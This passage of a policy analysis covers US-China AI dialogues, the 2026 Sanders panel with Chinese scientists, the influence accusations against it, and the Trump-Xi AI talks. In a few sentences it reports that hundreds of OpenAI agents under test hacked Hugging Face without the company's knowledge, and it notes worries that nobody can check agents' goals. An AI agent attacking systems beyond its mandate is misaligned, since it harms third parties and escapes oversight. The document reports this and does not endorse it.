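Such an agenda leaves out some of the most useful engineering and still doesn't solve every security problem. Guest and Williams deliberately set aside the possibility that attending a meeting makes someone an easier target for spies, which no choice of topic would prevent. They also note that some American policymakers object to Washington making concessions just to start a dialogue, and a careful agenda doesn't resolve that objection either.

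**Briefings to government.** The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect such briefings, even when no official attends the dialogue. Officials may also ask a delegate to raise an idea, to see how the other government reacts without proposing it themselves. Some organisers question their delegates after a meeting to guard against disinformation.

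Briefing the Pentagon is the best defence against the charge of working for Beijing, because participants who do so are open with their own government about the talks. But the briefings also make the talks less independent. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that joint testing of AI models could become a channel for American intelligence. A Chinese expert who knows that his American counterpart will brief the Pentagon has some reason to fear the same of the dialogue, which could make him more careful about what he says.

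### Who is missing

Concordia found in 2024 that most participants in the dialogues it studied were specialists in foreign policy or military affairs. Fewer were academic scientists, people from industry, or specialists in fields such as biological and computer security. These are the people who would know whether a proposed safety test works. An article in China-US Focus calls for a wider range of participants, including scientists and the private sector.

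Some groups have begun to fill the gaps. The scientists' series brought in policy experts and Chinese industry at its second meeting, and in 2024 the group that met in Thailand planned to discuss chemical and biological weapons. But these are individual examples, and Concordia's figures describe one moment, so they don't establish whether the balance across all the dialogues has changed since, or whether anyone left because of criticism.

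At the 2023 talks in Geneva, the American side included employees of leading AI developers, but some of the biggest Chinese technology companies were absent. An American engineer can't learn what ByteDance will do from a promise made by a university expert in Beijing. DailyAI's account does not establish why the companies were missing, and they may not have been invited.

Conservatives seem to be scarce as well. Founders Pledge writes that some Track II dialogues have "a slight liberal bias" and recommends including people from the right. It argues that participants with ties to both parties could help a dialogue survive a change of administration, and that Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. It doesn't count participants by party, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. Conservatives might stay away because they fear attack from their own side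 or think the talks are useless, or the organisers might know fewer of them.

If every American in a dialogue already favours cooperation, Chinese delegates may overestimate how much cooperation Congress would accept. An American who openly defends chip controls could correct that impression, and would also be hard for critics at home to dismiss as a dove.

### Looking for a chilling effect

*The Wire China* reported that Track II dialogues between the United States and China declined during Trump's first term and the pandemic and had returned by early 2024. The decline is poor evidence of fear, because travel to China was extremely difficult during the pandemic and relations between the governments had worsened.

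The AI dialogues also became less frequent after Trump returned to office. The Brookings series held nine rounds between October 2019 and February 2024, about one every six months. It then held three more by February 2025, but only two in the following sixteen months, judging by the total that Xiao and colleagues give for June 2026. The scientists met twice in 2024 and once each in 2025 and 2026. If an attack on one dialogue had frightened people away, it would probably have slowed only that dialogue. Both slowed at about the same time, so the cause was more likely something they shared, such as the new administration's lack of interest, or chance. There were too few meetings to tell which.

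Better data exist on Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, who faced a different threat from the people in these dialogues. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences, which led to investigations of university researchers over their ties to China. The department ended it in February 2022. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in 2023, Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022.

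Of those who answered, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying. This is close to a textbook chilling effect, because scientists who avoid grants for fear of making a mistake on a disclosure form are giving up a lawful activity.

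Worried scientists had more reason than contented ones to answer the survey, and thinking about leaving falls far short of leaving. The team also tracked researchers' actual moves through the affiliations on their papers, and found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were returning to China. However, better jobs and laboratories there would have drawn some of them back anyway.

The survey findings of Xie and colleagues don't apply well to the AI dialogues, because they concern fear of investigation and prosecution. A scientist who faces a criminal case can lose his career and his freedom, and a retired general whom a columnist calls naive faces no comparable threat. The survey shows that people who have done nothing wrong may give up lawful work when the threat is grave enough, not that ridicule has the same effect.

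The dialogue organisers could find out more at little expense. They know who accepted their invitations and who declined, so an outside researcher could survey both groups anonymously about their reasons. The researcher could also ask the organisers whom they didn't invite and why.

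## Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists, April 2026

Most conversations between American and Chinese experts about AI are private, but Senator Bernie Sanders held his in public, so anyone can check the attacks on it against the transcript. Critics began attacking the event before it started. On the evening of 29 April 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, hosted four researchers in a 75-minute livestream from the Capitol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, took part in Washington. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined by video from China. Much of the audience was congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible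 Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

### What the four researchers argued

Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" and asked why governments had not agreed a treaty on it, as they had on nuclear weapons. He then asked whether the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

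Tegmark thought the risk of ending civilisation was a good deal higher than that if companies built superintelligence without regulation. He wanted the United States to treat AI companies like sandwich shops, drug makers and carmakers, which must meet safety standards before they sell anything. He expected Washington and Beijing to stop racing towards superintelligence once they understood the danger, because neither wants a machine to overthrow it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, he said, but each knew that a nuclear war would destroy his own country. The argument depends on Beijing believing in the danger, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came away from the 2024 talks thinking that Chinese leaders found it rather abstract.

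Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if governments did nothing. He said companies are building agents, systems that act on their own for long periods, and nobody knows how to reliably give them the right goals or even check whether the agents have those goals. People often tell him that China would carry on if America stopped. He replied that Washington had never told Beijing that AI was out of hand and had to be stopped. He was right that Washington had never proposed stopping, but American officials did raise runaway AI in Geneva, and by their account the Chinese side dismissed it.

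Zeng agreed that superintelligence was dangerous, because scientists have no proven way to keep it safe. His institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat, and he traced all of them to human behaviour that AI systems learn from their data. He openly disagreed with Krueger about the longer term and hoped people could eventually build a "super altruistic" AI and live alongside it.

Xue, a scholar of science policy, was more cautious. He said international efforts were fragmented because people are uncertain about the risks, the technology moves faster than the rules, and rivalry keeps the main AI powers from cooperating. He described China's own approach as a series of quick, provisional rules that regulators update as they learn, and admitted that it had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He proposed "safe zones" of cooperation between the two countries, such as joint work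 on safety standards, and help for poorer countries that might otherwise go without AI.

In the transcript published by Pekingnology, neither Chinese guest mentions American data centres or export controls, which matters for some of the later accusations.

Sanders's questions to his Chinese guests were gentle. When he asked Xue about protecting children online, Xue said that China had new rules to ensure that information was accurate and true. Sanders thanked him and moved on without asking who in China decides what is true. He also did not ask either man about surveillance or military AI. He may have been trying to be polite to guests who had got up early for him. Even so, nobody on the panel challenged the favourable account of Chinese regulation that viewers heard, which is the best evidence in the transcript for calling the event naive.

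### The Chinese guests' official posts

Sanders told the audience that Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and that Zeng sits on it. Fox News added that the Ministry of Science and Technology backs the committee. Sanders also said that Xue was a senior fellow at Brookings and that Zeng had served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. He did not mention that Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, later emphasized that post.

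Both men advise the Chinese government, and Sanders knew it. Descriptions of their ties became stronger as others repeated them. The think tank's report calls them "Chinese government affiliates", while Bitcoin Magazine Podcast's *How China Hijacked Bernie & AOC's War on AI* (2026) told listeners that two of the four panellists "worked for the Chinese government". That phrase makes the two men sound like civil servants under orders, though it could literally apply to any professor at a public university. Their posts are still a reason to treat their public statements with caution.

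### Objections to the guests

The most senior critic was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the Trump administration's own AI talks with Beijing. Before the panel, he wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He mockingly accused Sanders of having once consulted Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela, on the economy, Domino Theory reported. Bessent also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard".

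That last complaint does apply to Xue's call for scientists from both countries to develop safety standards together, since Bessent wanted America to set them. Governments can reasonably disagree about this without either man being naive. The complaint about foreign nationals is weaker, because the guests gave their opinions on a livestream and had no say in what Congress did with them.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, made a similar argument. He pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore, and had restricted the founders from leaving China while it reviewed the deal. He wrote that Sanders wanted to give the same China "a seat at the table" when America decided how to handle AI. The Manus case is good evidence that Beijing guards its AI companies closely, but it has little bearing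 on whether an American should listen to two Chinese scholars, who made no decisions at the Capitol.

Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, called the panel "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to a Fox clip summary. This fear makes more sense for a closed exchange between engineers than for a public video call. The Chinese scientists joined from China (Domino Theory mistakenly reported that they were on stage), and the Chinese government could have watched the stream even if they hadn't taken part.

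Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, made the harshest accusation. According to the news aggregator Particle News, he called Sanders a threat to national security in a Fox Business interview. Particle News also noted that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Crawford's exact words and reasons are uncertain because the remark is known only from second-hand summaries. His accusation carries unusual weight because he oversees the intelligence agencies and people may assume he has seen secret evidence, though he has not been reported as claiming to have seen any.

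The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, told Stoll that it was hard to tell whether the American left was on China's side or just naive. These are separate accusations, and Lonsdale offered no evidence to help decide between them.

### Objections to cooperation with Beijing

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was the fairest of the named critics. He thought Sanders's worries about AI were overstated but said he respected them, and that Americans should be asking about child safety, local communities and jobs. He objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" while asking those questions. His objection was to the partnership itself, so it did not depend on whether Xue and Zeng were sincere. In the remarks Fox News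 published, he did not say what harm the conversation would do.

The *Washington Post* editorial that called cooperation a dangerous fantasy also claimed that Xue and Zeng "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". This overstates what they said. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that had not been effective enough, Zeng mentioned having once briefed the Security Council, and neither proposed putting the UN in charge.

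*Bernie the Dupe*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter column by Butler, describes Sanders in its subtitle as China's "useful AI idiot". Butler took the senator's worries about privacy and social isolation fairly seriously, but thought it absurd to respond to them by trusting the Chinese Communist Party, which uses its best technology to repress minorities and watch everyone else. He compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's former vice president, who ran for president in 1948 with communist support and, in Butler's view, let the Soviets fool him.

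Unlike many critics, Butler names the mistaken belief, but the transcript does not show that Sanders holds it. Sanders described the Cold War as a time of "mass antagonism and fear" in which two enemies still had reasons to avoid nuclear war. Tegmark said the countries could cooperate without trusting each other. Butler also concedes that Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons together to some extent, though he says only American force made the Soviets comply. That account supports negotiating from strength, so opposing talks would require a further argument.

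*Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026), a Townhall column by Joe Grogan, accused Sanders of appeasement, calling the event "AI surrender". But Sanders had nothing to surrender at the panel, since a single senator cannot sign a treaty or relax an export control.

Sanders had also held his view of China for years. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Don't Start Another Cold War*, he had already argued that problems such as climate change and pandemics required cooperation with Beijing, and called the growing hostility in Washington "distressing and dangerous". A critic can take this as a sign of stubborn naivety, but it also means that a recent Chinese influence campaign isn't needed to explain why he invited Chinese scientists.

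### The data-centre moratorium

Grogan and several other critics treated the panel as part of Sanders's campaign against data centres. On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, had introduced a bill to ban the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed wider regulation. Sanders's office said the bill was meant to "slow down the development of AI".

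The strongest argument that Sanders would help China is that his proposed moratorium would apply only in the United States and require nothing of Beijing in return. Two Democratic senators attacked it on those grounds. Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy", and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First".

Warner, however, made his remark the month before the panel. When Fox News reported on the planned event, it quoted him alongside a data-centre lobbyist and a think tank, both also criticising the bill. It added general remarks about competition with China from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. Guthrie's remarks came from a February policy review. A reader could easily conclude that all of them had condemned the meeting with Xue and Zeng.

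A person can consistently oppose the bill and support the panel, or the other way round. The panel's speakers wanted countries to restrain AI together, which would avoid the main weakness of a ban in one country. Critics can fairly point out that Sanders was pursuing both at once, and that his bill would still slow America down if the international effort failed. But that is a criticism of the bill, which he had introduced a month earlier and which the Chinese guests never mentioned.

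### How Sanders replied

Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen on the day of the panel, telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) also quoted him as saying that competition between the two countries did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe. The next day he wrote that he could not understand how anyone could ignore scientists who warned that AI might escape human control, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*.

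The comparison with Trump is a good reply to the objection that meeting Chinese people about AI is wrong in itself. It doesn't address the moratorium or the complaint that Sanders let state advisers speak unchallenged. A president with intelligence briefings and a negotiating team is also in a different position from a senator chairing a discussion. Sanders's office did not respond to Fox News before the outlet published its article on the planned event.

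As far as is known, neither Xue nor Zeng has publicly replied to their American critics. At the panel, Xue disputed the idea of a two-country race. Tegmark rejected using China as a reason to leave chatbots unregulated, and told the story of a mother whose son killed himself after a relationship with an AI companion.

Some people who share Sanders's fears sounded tougher on China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to win over conservatives, told Axios that Washington must talk to China "from a position of strength" and that the Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. He may believe that, or he may have chosen his words for his audience.

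### From dupe to instrument

Within weeks some writers went beyond calling Sanders a dupe and claimed that Beijing was working through him. On 15 May, in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called Sanders a "useful idiot" and wrote that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through him. The two claims are compatible if Rosen means that Sanders was an unwitting instrument. But orchestrating a campaign requires directing it, and Rosen's only support is the moratorium, a newspaper article by Sanders and the panel, all of them public. He describes no message or payment from Beijing behind any of them.

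Three days later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published a much longer case, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Sam Lyman, who wrote it, is the institute's head of research and a former senior speechwriter for Bessent, according to Fox News. The institute promotes bitcoin and openly campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Introducing Lyman as a podcast guest, The Dossier said he had learned first-hand in Corsicana, Texas, how manufactured opposition to infrastructure works. His background gives him an interest in the outcome as well as some knowledge of the subject, so the evidence matters more than who presented it.

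Lyman called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". He grants that Americans have legitimate worries about data centres' use of water and electricity, and that Washington may one day have to negotiate with Beijing on AI safety.

Chinese state media have run English-language stories blaming American data centres for rising electricity bills, while China subsidises up to half of the energy costs of its own. Lyman also lists state media appearances by the two guests. Zeng wrote an article for *China Daily* in 2022 that praised China's approach to AI ethics and echoed one of Xi's slogans, and the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed Xue in February 2025. Viewers of the panel would have benefited from knowing this. But it is fairly ordinary for a Chinese scholar to write for a Chinese newspaper, and it doesn't show that he joined Sanders's panel on instructions.

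Lyman also makes two errors that matter to his argument. He says that Xue attacked export controls on CGTN "less than three months" before joining the panel, when the gap was more than 14 months. He also says that Xue repeated the argument "on a US Senate platform", but Xue said nothing about export controls there. Without that claim, Lyman has much less evidence connecting Xue's remarks at the Capitol with a line in Chinese state media. Xue did complain about the "inaccurate narrative" of a race, but that is very different from campaigning against American data centres.

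**The Singham network.** Neville Roy Singham is an American living in Shanghai who funds left-wing non-profits. Lyman relies on a 2023 *New York Times* investigation that described a "global web of Chinese propaganda". Lyman says groups in the network have opposed export controls and American data centres. The People's Forum, one of the groups, defended its funding in 2021, calling Singham "a Marxist comrade" who had given most of his wealth to non-profits. The investigation is a serious reason to look at these groups, but it isn't evidence about Sanders, because Lyman describes no payment from Singham to Sanders and no contact between them.

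The closest link Lyman draws between foreign donors and Sanders's bill starts with Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire whose foundation gave $1,255,000 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform in 2024. That organisation was one of more than 230 that signed a letter in December 2025 calling for a national moratorium, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later. Lyman thinks the speed points to coordination. It may, since campaigners often work with sympathetic legislators, but that wouldn't show that Beijing was involved. Lyman gives no evidence that Wyss's grant came with Chinese instructions.

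Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and the others named in the report did not respond to Fox News's request for comment. Their silence is poor evidence for either side, though a detailed denial would have made the dispute easier to judge.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute later published a second part and an interactive site, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, which estimates that opposition has stalled about $23.6 billion in AI investment. The site's headline findings still list "2 of 4" panellists as affiliated with the Chinese state, next to figures showing billions in foreign donations. The panellists' posts are public record, but the layout may lead readers to assume a financial connection that the institute has not shown.

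### What investigators have found

There was a real Chinese operation against American data centres. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT the previous winter to write posts opposing the data centres. A private Chinese company, apparently working for provincial government clients, probably ran the accounts, whose operators posed as Americans. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) also reported OpenAI's judgement that the posts had reached few people. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's head of threat investigations, said that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded. OpenAI badly needs data centres and would gain if the public blamed China for the opposition to them, so its conclusion that the posts had little reach is fairly credible.

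Brumfiel found little direct evidence for the wider theory that China was paying local activists. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who is building a huge data centre in Utah, accused two groups there of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it, and one, Alliance for a Better Utah, reported only about $200,000 in revenue for 2024, in line with its usual income. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that O'Leary had used a graphic from Lyman's report in a video about foreign influence.

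Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, thinks that Chinese state media are probably exploiting complaints that Americans already had. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main claims in August and came to a similar view. He accepts that foreign interference has happened before and that groups linked to Singham have helped to block a data centre in one or two places, but he thinks they account for little of the change in opinion. In one poll he cites, voters were evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025, but 71 per cent were against one in May 2026. A few little-read fake accounts could hardly have caused a swing that large. This does not rule out a more effective operation that nobody has found.

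Allies of American companies also try to influence the debate. Domino Theory cites a report in *Wired* that Build American AI, a non-profit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, paid influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China". The campaign is relevant when judging a wave of posts that accuse critics of AI of helping Beijing, though it doesn't make the warnings about China false.

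No court, agency or congressional committee is known to have found that Sanders, Tegmark or Krueger acted for Beijing. In June Guthrie asked the FBI director and two White House technology advisers for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence over data centres. House committees have sent letters to groups in the Singham network, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked for a decision on whether the network's American affiliates should register as foreign agents. Lyman acknowledged that, when he wrote, nobody had charged any of these groups under the foreign-agents law or revoked their tax exemptions.

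### The Future of Life Institute

Tegmark also founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against unregulated AI, and critics tied the institute to China's aims as well. The Dossier made this argument most fully in *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, which describes Sanders, Tegmark, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the two Chinese guests as all wanting to halt American technology. Bannon had signed a declaration on AI that Tegmark promoted in March, and Tegmark joked at the panel about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition".

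The newsletter's evidence is that these people appeared to want the same thing. It identifies no Chinese money in the institute's accounts and no instruction to Tegmark. The guests also did not ask for what the article attributes to them. Zeng said he was not against powerful AI, and Xue praised rules that had supported "China's AI advancement in a balanced way". Both men backed the statement against superintelligence, which would also restrain Chinese laboratories.

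The Dossier has a better point about enforcement. If Washington could stop its own companies but could not check China's, a global ban on superintelligence might in practice apply only to America. Tegmark said at the panel that neither government would want to build something that could overthrow it. That danger might deter a cautious leader, but his argument would not reassure anyone who thinks Beijing would take the risk. People can disagree about verification and Chinese motives without questioning Tegmark's loyalty. The institute is not known to have replied to the article.

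### Sanders after the panel

On 11 May, shortly before Trump flew to Beijing, Sanders welcomed the news that Trump and Xi would discuss AI. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, published by his Senate office, asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines", to ensure that models were safe and effective, and to move towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Although critics had just called him naive, Sanders did not specify which kinds of technical information the scientists should share.

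Trump and Xi agreed to a formal AI dialogue at that summit. After that, it was harder to argue that Sanders had been wrong to talk to Chinese experts about AI at all. His panel probably had little to do with the agreement, because newspapers had reported before the panel that AI might be on the summit's agenda. Sanders mentioned the reports that evening and said he was "surprised and delighted".

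Sanders kept calling for a deal with Beijing. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. When the heads of several AI companies said that month that they favoured slowing down, he called it a start and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*. He also argued for a Trump–Xi pause to a conservative audience in an article for Fox News. The Daily Wire responded with *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, whose headline accused him of helping large American technology companies. In April it had accused him of partnering with China.

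There is no record of any penalty for taking part in the panel. Sanders stayed in the Senate and kept proposing AI laws, and Tegmark returned to Capitol Hill that September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 9 September that Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing for senators on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The session, on 16 September, was private, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Stan named three speakers: Tegmark; Hinton, who had left Google so that he could warn about AI (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*, 2026); and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models.

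None of the three works in China, and the public could not watch. Sanders has not said that the attacks in April led him to meet in private and leave out Chinese guests, and a briefing for senators has a different purpose from a public discussion of international cooperation. His calls for a treaty with Xi that same month suggest the criticism had not changed his mind about dealing with Beijing.

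After the briefing, Tegmark told Cirrone that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously (*MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, 2026). He asked for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the agency that approves American medicines. He had made much the same proposal in April, using sandwich shops as an illustration.

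## The Trump administration's own AI talks with Beijing, 2026

Two weeks after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mocked Senator Sanders for asking Chinese scholars about AI, Donald Trump flew to Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping that their governments would hold AI talks. Bessent then had to justify his own contacts with Beijing.

### How the administration came to want talks

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That June the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vance and other officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. He thinks a dialogue with China had no chance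 because Washington did not want one. Gewirtz is describing his political opponents, but the speech and the renaming support his account of their general attitude.

Gewirtz attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed officials in Washington in spring 2026. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners. Once the company began briefing people on the model, Gewirtz says, officials realised that dangerous capabilities already existed and left the United States badly exposed. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, argued that if Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, they will have a model like Mythos in nine months, and criminals may get hold of it too. Even an official who cares only about beating China therefore has a reason to care how well Chinese companies test their models.

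Bessent's testimony to a House committee in September fits this timing. He said that in March the Treasury had begun asking large financial institutions about AI risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, and that the administration had spent six months on a framework for speeding up AI while keeping safeguards. The Treasury therefore had a reason to worry about models like Mythos apart from Bessent's job as a trade negotiator.

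Expectations for the Beijing summit were low. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he thought the Americans were the ones pushing to discuss AI, though he had no inside information. He doubted that the two sides would agree on a grand bargain or on a hotline that both would use immediately when something went wrong. Gewirtz expected the leaders to agree that AI mattered and leave the details to others. They largely did that, agreeing to a formal dialogue without settling what it would do.

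### The slow summer

The governments had apparently still not held a session of the dialogue by mid-September, and relations had soured over trade. In late July, Bessent held talks to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the talks complaining that China had continued to "escalate and cause chaos" with measures against American firms.

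On 8 September three American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models, and that the Chinese government might have known. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported the accusation and also that the American and Chinese governments were preparing AI safety talks for mid-September.

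A week before Xi arrived, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* quoted Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying it was "entirely unlikely" that the planned session would take place in time. The article also reported that Trump's team remained divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Top officials, speaking anonymously, doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. They were making the same argument about their own administration's policy that outside critics make against people like Sanders.

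Trump's public remarks did not suggest he was preparing to negotiate. That week he called the growing concern over AI dangers a "hoax" and wrote that a strong and smart president was the only protection the country needed. He also accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres. The Los Angeles Times questioned whether he would negotiate in good faith, a doubt Americans more often raise about Beijing.

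There were some signs that Beijing was taking the danger more seriously. China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An unnamed American official told the newspaper that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Xi had mentioned loss of control over technology in a July speech and that China was closely watching incidents in the United States. In one of these, also in July, some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge.

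Daniel Remler, who went to Geneva for the State Department in 2024, was less persuaded. He accepted that the party would hate an AI it could not control, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, particularly when it believed it was behind. He thought the Trump administration was ready to engage and "rightfully cautious".

### The dialogue and the incident channel

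In meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Late on 25 September the White House announced the channel along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November.

The name can mislead because Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what everyone else calls AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built yet. A dialogue with this title could be limited to today's chatbots. Before the summit, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that advised Sanders on his bill to ban superintelligence, had urged Washington to put superintelligence in the researchers' sense explicitly on the agenda, with each country monitoring the other.

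Both governments confirmed the channel the next day and also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though the analysts it cited thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. These details would matter if, for example, OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick message from Washington could have calmed things down. But OpenAI learned what its agents had done only when the victim told it, so Washington would have had nothing to report until then. The speed of any warning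 through the channel depends on how quickly companies notice their own accidents and tell their governments.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a Singapore news site.

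These versions differ in what they cover. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. Firing such a gun is a military decision, so the broad version would seem to cover it, but it is hardly a major military operation. Bessent did not say what "involved" means either. It could mean that a person approves each strike, monitors strikes and can stop them, or only switches the system on.

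VOA reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered a narrower subject, but the governments published its wording. Without a text, either government can later claim the understanding meant something else, and outsiders have only Bessent's word for what Xi accepted. Bessent had reason to make the meeting sound productive, since he was listing the major achievements of Trump's trip. But he may have accurately summarized a conversation that the two sides chose not to write down.

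Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agreed with the aim. He told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or widen a war. The dialogue could usefully work through some without either side having to reveal a weapon's design.

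### How Bessent justifies the talks

Bessent gave his main defence of the talks at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June. He said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that at the same event he called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI, above safety and job losses.

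The line was not in Bessent's prepared speech. The Treasury's text, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, does not mention AI talks with China. In it, Bessent lists AI among the industries in which America must lead and promises a response to adversaries who steal technology. But the line was more than a stray remark, because he had used the same argument during the Beijing summit in May.

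The argument is politically useful with hawks who fear that dialogue will slow America down, because it makes dialogue conditional on America not slowing down. American companies like this reasoning too. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in September, "You cannot do safety from second place."

Bessent's claim about Beijing is harder to judge. Chan observed that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind, which supports the claim. But Remler's doubt counts against it, since a country that is behind has reason to refuse limits until it catches up. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little. Other things had changed by 2026, including the arrival of Mythos and the alarm Chan detected in Chinese speeches. America's lead may have helped, but Bessent has offered no evidence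 that it was the main reason.

His tone hardened in September. He told an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, and he told the House committee that Chinese developers were committing theft by training their models on the output of American ones. Yeni Şafak also quoted him as saying that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, and that he felt this strongly as "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI". It would be difficult to call him soft on Beijing, but a few weeks later he asked the Chinese to warn him about accidents.

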